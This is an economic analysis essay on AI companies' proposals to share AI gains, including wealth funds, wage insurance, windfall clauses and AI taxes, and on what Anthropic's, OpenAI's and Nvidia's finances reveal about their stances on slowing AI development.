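In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic framework with different policies for different levels of unemployment. If unemployment is about 5%, which is close to normal, Anthropic wants the government to give every American a capital account, a small investment fund in their own name. The federal government already opens such accounts for newborns, but as Amodei points out, they can hold only index funds. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and would let the accounts be funded with shares in AI companies. People could withdraw money to retrain or move.

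These accounts grow slowly. A $1,000 government deposit that earns 7% a year grows to about $2,000 in ten years, which is less than two weeks' pay for someone earning $60,000 a year. Anthropic concedes that the accounts can't make up for a job lost in the near future.

Wage insurance would help sooner. If a claims handler on $60,000 loses her job and takes one that pays $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference would give her $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes pay for themselves, because people return to work sooner and claim less in benefits. It acknowledges that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Anthropic also wants tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them, though some of that money would go to companies that would have kept their staff anyway.

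If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would want unemployment benefits to be extended automatically and people who had used them up to receive a monthly payment. It would also support regulations and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement", provided they applied to every firm.

The most radical ideas are meant for a scenario in which unemployment rises above "historical peaks". They include a universal basic income, AI wealth funds and new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them. It doesn't specify which peak it means. American unemployment reached about 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933, so the threshold could differ by many millions of jobs depending on the peak chosen.

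Taxpayers in general would pay for nearly everything in the first two stages. AI companies would start paying large sums only in the last stage, where Anthropic promises to pay its "fair share" but names no tax rate. Anthropic has put up some of its own money, including $200 million for research on which policies work and $150 million for a fellowship programme. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* noted that "scant details" were available about the research money.

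OpenAI's plan came out in April and is more specific about who would pay. According to The Decoder, it proposes higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and a public wealth fund. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes safety nets that would switch on automatically. OpenAI also wants trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. Paying the same wage for 32 hours instead of 40 would raise employers' hourly labor costs by 25%, giving them a stronger reason to automate unless workers also produced 25% more per hour.

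Senator Bernie Sanders's staff proposed a robot tax and a 32-hour week six months before OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Sanders is a fierce critic of OpenAI, but the two agree on several policies. He wants Congress to enact them, whereas the paper calls OpenAI's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

### A public fund that owns AI shares

A public wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies and pay citizens a yearly dividend, much as Alaska does with its oil money. OpenAI discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year and offered to help start a fund by donating 1% to 5% of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman has suggested that all the leading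 AI companies give 5%.

President Trump said in June that the government might take such stakes. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out". Trump had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. However, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for giving the public a share of OpenAI.

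A bill Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The Trusted Professional reports that it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI-related activities, including data centres and robotics. It would therefore reach well beyond the labs. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public.

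Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A fund with a 5% stake in AI companies would pay far less. If the companies are worth $10 trillion, the stake is worth $500 billion. Paying out 4% of that a year gives $20 billion, or about $59 for each of 340 million Americans.

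| Fund | Value of the companies | Paid out each year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $850 billion | 4% | $5 |
| 5% of all AI companies | $10 trillion | 4% | $59 |
| 50% of all AI companies | $10 trillion | 4% | $588 |
| Sanders's fund | $14 trillion | 5% | $1,029 |

None of these would replace a wage. A fund that owned half the shares in AI companies and paid out 4% of its value a year could give everyone $10,000 a year only if the companies were worth $170 trillion. Sanders's $7 trillion figure is probably too high, because it uses share prices from before the tax. Investors who had just lost half their shares would worry that the "one-time" tax might be repeated, and would pay less for the remaining shares.

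A 5% stake is also worth less than it sounds. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, and the stake would give the public 5% of what remains, about the same as raising the tax rate to 25%. But unlike a higher tax rate, shares can carry votes, and the public gains as soon as investors expect higher profits, even if the company is still losing money.

*16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) says an AI fund would require "many hard choices". One is whether the government should vote its shares. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Votes would give the public some control over AI, but a president could also use them to reward friendly companies. Another choice is whether to keep the AI shares or gradually exchange them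 for a mix of investments. The mix would pay less if AI companies prospered but would protect the dividend if they failed.

### Taxes on AI, capital and extreme profits

A tax on AI use and a tax on AI profits would fall on different people. In the earlier example, a lab must charge $3 per task to cover its costs, and a lab without competitors can charge $9. If labs compete and the government takes 20% of revenue, the price has to rise to $3.75, so customers pay the tax. If one lab has no competitors and the government takes 20% of its excess profit, the lab pays $1.20 per task and has no reason to change its price. A tax on use, measured in computing power or tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), is harder to avoid by moving profits abroad, but it discourages even the most useful applications.

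Amodei suggests paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Shareholders pay capital gains tax only when they sell. If a founder's shares rise from $10 billion to $12 billion and the founder sells none, the founder owes no capital gains tax that year, however high the rate. A 5% wealth tax would take $600 million, but the founder might have to sell shares to pay it, and if the company is private, someone would have to estimate its value.

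The "windfall clause," which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would rely on contracts instead of taxes. An AI company would promise, while it was still small, to give away part of its profits if they ever became a noticeable share of the world economy. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a company that makes $100 billion owes nothing and one that makes $2 trillion owes about $171 billion. The money would benefit people everywhere, including in countries with no AI industry to tax.

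A company has reason to sign early, when success looks unlikely and the expected cost of the promise is small. If it sees one chance in a thousand of owing $171 billion a year, the expected cost is $171 million a year. That cost rises as success becomes more likely, which gives the company a strong reason to escape the promise.

OpenAI, for example, capped investors' returns from 2019, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones. Anything above the cap would have gone to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit got 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold. The non-profit may do better under the new terms if OpenAI is very successful, but the cap would have given the public far more if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which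 is the case the windfall clause is about.

### What companies have sought on tax

Companies usually deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits over several years. In July 2025, Congress permanently allowed them to deduct the full cost in the first year. At a tax rate of 21%, a company that buys $10 billion of chips still saves $2.1 billion in tax, but gets it all in the first year instead of $420 million a year for five years. At an interest rate of 8%, getting the money early is worth about $290 million.

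Meta told investors that the law would significantly reduce its federal tax payments. It also restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs, which technology companies and their trade groups had lobbied for over many years. Manufacturers and many other businesses wanted these changes too, so they weren't specifically a favour to the AI industry. But they make it cheaper to replace workers with machines, because employers get no similar help with payroll taxes. Anthropic itself points out in its framework that America taxes labour much more heavily than capital.

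In October 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House urging that a 35% tax credit for chip factories also cover AI data centres. The credit could be worth up to $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre, twelve times as much as the faster write-off. Six months later, OpenAI proposed higher taxes on AI profits. A company can consistently support both, but together they would have taxpayers pay now in return for money they might get later.

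Most states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost more than $900 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the legislature's auditors. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, lobbies states to keep such exemptions. The auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the exempted investment would not have come to Virginia otherwise. That gives Virginia a good reason to keep its exemption, but it is a poor argument for such exemptions nationally, since most of those data centres would have gone to another state. The states are competing with each other much as the labs are, and all the competing states lose revenue.

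Investors have fought taxes on capital more openly. In 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said a major reason they supported Trump was President Biden's plan to tax the unrealised gains of people worth more than $100 million.

There is less evidence of the labs lobbying for the taxes they have floated. OpenAI's talks about donated shares are the main reported example of lobbying for one of these plans. To promote the rest, OpenAI listed an inbox for comments, a workshop in Washington and grants of up to $100,000. The list did not include drafting or backing a tax bill. By August the company had chosen 14 projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Anthropic says it isn't yet advocating its candidate taxes. Federal lobbying reports don't record positions, so they can't show what either company supports in private.

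### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40, on California's November ballot, would have charged billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth. Ninety per cent of the money would have gone to health care. Voters rejected the measure by 52.9% to 47.1% in the count of 9 November, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

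A health-care workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, provided almost all of the $32 million behind the tax. Much of the opposition's money came through a committee, Building a Better California. The state's campaign-finance regulator lists $158.5 million from the committee against Proposition 40 and $218 million for Propositions 41 and 42, two rival measures written to conflict with the tax (FPPC, 2026). Those sums together are nearly five times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

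Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave the committee more than $100 million. By August the venture capitalist John Doerr had given $7.5 million, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe $7 million and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt more than $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). Brin had also given $500,000 to defeat a San Francisco tax on companies with highly paid executives, and voters rejected the tax in June (Fox Business, *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies with highly paid executives*, 2026).

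The amounts make financial sense given the size of the tax. Someone worth $250 billion would have owed $12.5 billion, so a $100 million donation would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of owing the tax by at least 0.8 percentage points.

The campaign's money may not have decided the vote, because Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed the tax and economists disagreed about whether it would help the state's budget. A Berkeley poll in October found 45% in favour and 43% against, with the rest undecided. A Hoover Institution paper estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion, but that the state would eventually lose more than that as billionaires moved away. A paper co-written by one of the tax's drafters estimated that it would raise about $100 billion, and found that billionaires pay the state about $3.2 billion a year in income tax. At that rate, even if they all left at once,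 the lost income tax would take about 31 years to cancel out $100 billion in revenue, or about nine years to cancel out Hoover's $30 billion.

The opponents also won Proposition 42, a lasting ban on new state taxes on personal property, including business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. It led by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted when the Associated Press said it was set to pass, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). California can still raise its income tax, including on capital gains, but a state version of Sanders's tax on AI shares would now probably be unconstitutional.

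*California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) points out that the ban also stops Democratic leaders who wanted a better-designed asset tax from passing one. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that the union plans to try again in 2028. The union could put another constitutional amendment on the ballot, which needs only a simple majority to pass, so the ban may restrict legislators more than voters.

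OpenAI and Anthropic, which wrote plans to share the gains, are not among the largest donors on either side of the three tax measures, although each gave $500,000 to support a housing bond on the same ballot. The lists show only the top ten donors to each committee, so they don't rule out smaller gifts or money passed through other groups. Executives' attitudes also varied. Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, said in January that he was "perfectly fine" with the billionaire tax. Amodei warned other billionaires that month that if they didn't support a good tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". Mark Zuckerberg prepared to pay the billionaire tax, agreeing to stay in California for eight years in return for non-voting Meta shares that he could sell without losing control.

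### Do these plans buy acceptance?

Critics suspect that the labs are offering the public a small share of the profits in return for permission to develop AI quickly. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect it. If a safety rule cut the value of AI shares by 20%, a $500 billion public fund would lose $100 billion, and the companies would surely cite that loss when lobbying Congress against the rule.

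However, giving away 5% of OpenAI would cost the other shareholders $42.5 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. They would break even if government ownership made the remaining shares 5.3% more valuable, for instance because investors expected gentler rules or a rescue in a crisis. That is possible but far from certain. The criticism that the plans cost their proposers little is much stronger for research grants and for taxes with no specified rate.

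The labs' defenders reply that a company can only make proposals. Anthropic argues that only governments can set binding rules for the whole industry and "comprehensively support workers" through the transition. A lab that taxed itself would raise much less money than a law would, and it would help its competitors. These are fair reasons for Anthropic not to fund a basic income itself, but they don't explain why a company that lobbies hard for export controls and safety laws can't also lobby for a tax. Anthropic has included automation taxes in a public list of ideas since 2025, but notes that the list doesn't necessarily represent its positions. It may be waiting for better evidence. Anthropic says its research fund will study how to give workers a stake in AI's growth "before disruption arrives".

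### Can sharing the gains replace a slowdown?

Payments are no substitute for a slowdown for people whose main worry is catastrophe, because a dividend of $59, or even $10,000, does nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Slowing frontier research also does little to share the gains, since the owners of existing models would keep earning from them.

For job losses, slowing automation and compensating workers can partly substitute for each other. Most models that support slowing or taxing automation do so because governments can't fully compensate the workers it hurts. With generous wage insurance, there would be less reason to slow adoption. But a displaced worker may want a career as well as an income, and Amodei thinks meaning and purpose matter more in the end. He describes policy as a way of "buying us time" to work this out, by slowing job loss as well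 as by supporting people who lose their jobs.

More time also makes the gains easier to share. Congress needs time to pass a tax, and states need it to repair the computer systems that took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic. A four-month delay would help a little with both, but it would do almost nothing for capital accounts, which grow by only about 2% in that time.

A public fund could make a slowdown politically harder or easier, depending on its design. In 1999, Alaskans voted by 83% to 17% against letting the state spend some of their oil fund's earnings on government services, which suggests that people strongly defend a dividend once they have it. If the dividend came only from AI shares, voters might resent anything that lowered AI profits. Alaska's fund now invests worldwide, so a bad year for oil has little effect on the dividend, and an AI fund could diversify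 in the same way. Sanders's fund would also use its votes to give the public, in his words, "the ability to slow it down". Its members would have to weigh slowing AI against the $1,000 they were sending everyone each year.

The timing of the plans matters more than how generous they sound. Anthropic would delay the largest transfers until unemployment had passed its historical peak, when AI companies might be much richer and workers would have less bargaining power. Billionaires and their allies have just spent more than $370 million to stop a one-time 5% tax on their wealth in one state. Congress could instead pass a tax now that would take effect only if labour's share of national income fell below a set level. The tax would cost AI companies nothing if their effect on jobs turned out to be small, and a company that expects to pay its fair share later would have little reason to oppose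 it.

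## What company finances show about motives and about who gains

A listed company has to publish audited accounts, and investors can sue its executives for misleading them. The accounts are therefore a better guide than executives' interviews to what the company would lose from a slowdown, though they are a much worse guide to what the executives believe.

### Nvidia and its largest customers

Nvidia has the simplest stake. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of its revenue, or 93%. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. If a slowdown cut its data-centre sales by a tenth, its operating profit would fall by about $8 billion a quarter, or roughly a tenth.

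Nvidia's supply commitments, the money it has promised its own suppliers, have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate, and Nvidia would still owe much of it if its customers stopped ordering. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, so restrictions on those models would now hurt Nvidia more directly.

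But a slowdown would not put 93% of Nvidia's revenue at risk. The waiting period Amodei proposes would limit what a lab does with a new model, but the lab would still need chips to serve its customers. The cap on computing power he suggested in September would have hurt Nvidia far more.

More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. The table gives four large technology companies' first forecasts of their 2026 capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting buildings and equipment. Information on some of the contracts comes from inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's page about Anthropic.

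| Company | First forecast for 2026 | A large long-term commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | Anthropic is to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud in ten years |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | Anthropic is to get about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, through Broadcom, from 2027 to 2031 |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | A $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana, mostly paid for by outside investors |
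| Microsoft | No calendar-year forecast; it spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 | OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of computing |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta can't recover what they spent on a data centre by closing it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could rent out the computing capacity, since they already sell computing to thousands of businesses. Meta builds mainly for itself and gets nearly all its revenue from advertising. That business would easily survive a slowdown, but Meta is spending heavily to catch up with the leading labs, and a rule that stopped it from catching up would waste much of that money.

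### How commitments make slowing down expensive

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed years in advance to pay for computing, much of it whether or not anyone uses it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. In June, its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

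Anthropic had $900.9 billion in compute commitments, according to the version of its prospectus filed on 10 November, with some payments running until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Payments after those 12 months average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so it can't cover those payments for long without growing.

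The total includes some payments that Anthropic could avoid. A week earlier it had put its commitments at $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was conditional or came with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Either side can end its $15 billion-a-year contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) says the $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments for computing.

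In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Stopping research would have saved about 80% of the combined bill if Anthropic could have returned its research chips. But a lab that has promised to pay for its chips saves nothing by stopping unless it can use them to serve more customers or rent them to someone else. In an industry-wide slowdown, every lab would try to do this at once, and the price of computing would fall.

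Debt increases the number of people who would lose money in a slowdown. In June Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a deal of roughly $36 billion, not yet confirmed as closed, in which a separate company would borrow money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom was to protect the lenders holding the safest debt against some of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected. If a slowdown stopped Anthropic from paying its rent, Broadcom and the lenders would share the losses, though neither trains a frontier model.

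A slowdown would also save the labs some money. A model that costs $5 billion to train and stays competitive for six months has to earn over $800 million a month to cover that cost. If a slowdown kept it competitive for a year, it would have to earn only half as much each month. This helps a lab only if its rivals slow down too.

Anthropic could also pay its bills from savings for a while. It had $131 billion on hand before the share sale (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and the sale brought in about $117 billion after expenses (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Together these sums would cover the first year's commitments three and a half times over, so the commitments make a slowdown expensive for Anthropic but not impossible.

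### OpenAI's delayed share sale

OpenAI depends more on its investors. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of almost $21 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, 46 times its 2025 revenue.

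In September Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Berkowitz reports that Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Altman later said the sale would wait until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". Basu points out that at the same time the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, about $550 billion more than in the spring.

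The delay is weak evidence that OpenAI is willing to lose money for safety. It freed Altman from public shareholders who would watch the share price every day. But a company that can raise $30 billion privately gives up little by waiting, and one that loses more than it earns may prefer to put off publishing detailed accounts.

### What share prices can and can't show

If investors think a rule will hurt a company, its shares should fall when the rule becomes more likely. An event study measures this by estimating how the share would have moved anyway. The researcher takes a period before the news, often about a year, and fits a line:

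expected return = α + β × market return

β is how strongly the share's return usually responds to the market's, and α is the share's average return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to understand it.

On 15 April 2025, for example, Nvidia disclosed that new export rules would cost it up to $5.5 billion. Its shares fell by about 7% the next day, but the whole market fell by 2.2%. If α is zero and β is 2, Nvidia's expected return was −4.4% and its abnormal return was about −2.6%. We can't attribute all of that to the export rules, because the chairman of the Federal Reserve gave a gloomy speech about tariffs on the afternoon of 16 April, which may have worried investors in chip makers more than other investors.

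Small effects on share prices are hard to detect. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points a day, a researcher can't confidently distinguish a move of less than about 4% from chance. Suppose a pacing law would reduce a company's value by 5%, and an essay raises the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points. The shares should fall by 0.5%, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

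Economists have used the method to study progress in AI. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang (2023) found that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the companies whose workers' tasks were most exposed to AI beat shares in the least exposed companies by more than 0.4% a day. Investors apparently expected the owners of the most exposed companies to gain. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) looked at bonds and found that long-term interest rates tended to fall after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Rates would be expected to rise if investors were becoming more confident of explosive growth.

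No one appears to have published an event study of news about pacing, including the weekend of 12 September 2026, when Amodei's essay came out and the leaders of three other labs endorsed it. The essay appeared on a Saturday, so investors could not trade American shares until Monday the 14th. By then they were also reacting to Altman's announcement about OpenAI's share sale and Sacks's attack on Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which was listed yet. Researchers could not isolate the essay's effect from that one day's move in Nvidia's or Alphabet's shares.

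Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges unsettled some start-ups that build products on their models, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*. This hurts the labs, though how much is unknown.

Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers could use its share price to test its critics' claim that a pacing law would protect the leading labs. If the claim is right, news that makes such a law more likely should raise Anthropic's share price and lower the share prices of companies trying to catch up. If pacing would be a sacrifice for Anthropic, its shares should fall.

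The first opportunity came on 30 November, when Amodei published the second essay. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83. They closed at around $97 on the first day and $88.91 on the second, as technology shares fell generally, and dropped below $83 within a week. By 4 December, Fortune reported, they were about 45% above $83. So the shares did well over a period that included the essay, as the critics would predict, but new shares are volatile, and plenty of other AI news came out in those two weeks.

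### Do financial stakes predict positions?

Nvidia and Meta have clear financial reasons to oppose a slowdown. Nvidia sells more chips when labs race. Meta is spending over $100 billion in a year to catch up with other labs, and in a slowdown it would have to overtake them under a government's supervision. The other companies' motives are harder to judge because they have financial reasons both to support a slowdown and to oppose it.

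| Company | Reason to oppose a slowdown | Reason to support one | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Lower chip sales | Little | Against |
| Meta | Heavy spending on catching up | A capability threshold would stop its rivals first | Against |
| Google | Heavy spending on data centres | It is a leading lab | For, details open |
| Microsoft | Computing sales to labs | Slower progress makes it easier to keep up | For, with a reservation |
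| SpaceXAI | SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic | A threshold would let it catch up | For |
| OpenAI | Needs growth to attract investors | It is a leading lab | For |
| Anthropic | Fixed bills for computing | It is a leading lab | For |

When a company has financial reasons both to support and to oppose pacing, those reasons can explain almost any position after the fact, but they don't predict which one it will take. Google supports pacing, and its critics say this is because of its lead. If it had opposed pacing, everyone would have pointed to its data centres as the reason.

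As in the dispute over the oversight body, capital spending doesn't predict which companies support a slowdown and which oppose it. Being ahead in the race doesn't predict this either, because Musk supports a slowdown even though his company is behind. The best predictor is probably whether a company earns money from the race itself, as Nvidia does, or bears its costs. But Nvidia is the only example of the first kind, so this comes close to explaining a single case.

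A fairer test would be to look at changes over time. If a company's position changes when its interests do, and only then, its position is probably financially motivated. Nvidia would be worth watching. In November, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC bought a total of $26 billion of shares in Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026). Nvidia's purchase is too small to change its interests. Even if it had bought all $26 billion, a 20% rise in the shares would earn it $5.2 billion, less than it would lose in one quarter from a 10% fall in data-centre sales.

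### Two readings of Anthropic's share sale

Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, and Anthropic published its prospectus six weeks later. The company's initial public offering in November raised $93.5 billion, more than any previous IPO.

One reading is that Anthropic means what it says, because a company that wanted only to sell shares would not tell investors that the government should be able to stop its training runs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders who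 wanted Anthropic to go faster could not outvote them.

There is also some evidence of restraint. Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

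The less flattering reading is that the alarm helps to sell the shares, because a warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet also advertises its power to investors. Karpf writes that Amodei's concern takes "a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and points out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus supports this. He finds that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, which is what makes Amodei want to slow down, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. A month later Anthropic did adopt a 14-day wait by itself, but it had already sold the shares.

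The prospectus's warnings are poor evidence for either reading. Anthropic tells investors that AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. But companies list risks largely to protect themselves if investors later claim they weren't warned. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so leaving that danger out would have invited lawsuits whether or not his colleagues believed in it.

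The two readings overlap because, in the race game, even a lab that sincerely wants a binding rule does better by racing until the rule arrives, and racing takes money. Anthropic's finances rule out the most cynical version, in which pacing would cost it nothing, since most of its computing goes to research and it has promised to pay for more. They also rule out the most generous version, in which it puts safety ahead of staying at the frontier. The $117 billion it kept would help it equally to survive a slowdown or to win a race, so what it does with the money will be better evidence of its motives than the sale was.

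### Founders, investors and employees

According to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), each of Anthropic's founders held about $20 billion of its shares the day after trading began, for a total of about $142 billion. Amazon and Google together held $316 billion, more than twice as much. Estimates of the company's total value that week ranged from $1.1 trillion in that article to $1.5 trillion in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), probably because they counted different classes of shares.

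Most of the founders' wealth is in unsold shares. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, or 1.4% of $20 billion. When the price fell from $97 to $85 on the second day, each founder's shares lost about $2.9 billion in value, but their income didn't change. The seven founders also couldn't all sell at $85, because selling 1.7 billion shares at once would push the price down.

Paper wealth is still useful to a founder, who can borrow against shares without selling them and use their votes. But the national accounts leave capital gains out of national income, so even an enormous rise in AI share prices doesn't reduce labour's share of that income. High share prices may reflect large profits that investors expect in 2035, but income will move to capital only if those profits arrive.

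Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at $79.4 billion, using the price from the company's last private funding round. By the second day of trading, the pledge was worth about $114 billion. Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and if the founders keep their promise, each will have about $4 billion left.

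The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders can choose the recipients and the timing. As Sataua explains, they could give away 98% of their shares and still keep their part in the special vote that controls the company. The pledges therefore reduce inequality of wealth much more than inequality of power. They may also create new allies for Anthropic, since charities waiting for its shares will lose money if a law lowers the share price.

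Anthropic has also set aside shares for a Public Benefit Fund, which may support non-profits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. The fund's shares were worth about $50 billion at the private price, or roughly $70 billion at the offer price. At the offer price, paying out 4% a year would provide $2.8 billion, or about $8 for each American if split equally. The money would do far more good if it went to people who had lost their jobs, since it could give 280,000 of them $10,000 each.

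Early investors made the largest gains relative to what they put in. Sound Ventures, a firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, turned $435 million into $7 billion, and Iconiq's investment of just over $6 billion has grown to more than $26 billion. Venture firms mostly invest other people's money and typically keep about 20% of the profit. On those terms, Sound's managers would get $1.3 billion and its investors the rest. Investors in such funds are mainly rich families, university endowments and pension funds.

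Thousands of employees became rich too, and the value of their shares when they received them counts as labour income. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, for roughly 4,000 people. That is about $6 billion, enough to pay 100,000 people $60,000 each. If an AI company replaced those 100,000 people and paid their combined wages to its engineers, labour's share of income would stay the same, but inequality among workers would rise sharply.

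Anthropic's staff have also promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars, and the company has said it will match their gifts, as Amodei wrote in January.

### Everyone else who owns shares

About 62% of American adults told Gallup in 2025 that they owned shares, including through funds and retirement accounts. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey found that 58% of families did. The typical family that owned shares had about $52,000 worth. Most Americans therefore gain something when AI shares rise, but most of them gain little.

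The Federal Reserve also estimates that in 2025 the richest 1% of households held about half of all the corporate shares and mutual funds that households own, and the poorest 50% held about 1%. The table applies those proportions to a $1 trillion rise in the value of AI shares. It assumes that American households own all AI shares, and that each group owns the same percentage of them as it does of other shares.

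| Households, by wealth | Share of the gain | Average gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | $370,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $30,000 |
| Next 40% | 12% | $2,200 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $150 |

These figures overstate the concentration somewhat, because the Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately, and ordinary workers own a larger share of those. A worker with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had about $8,000 in Nvidia at the end of 2025, probably without choosing it. The same fund owns shares in Amazon and Alphabet, and so indirectly owns a small part of Anthropic.

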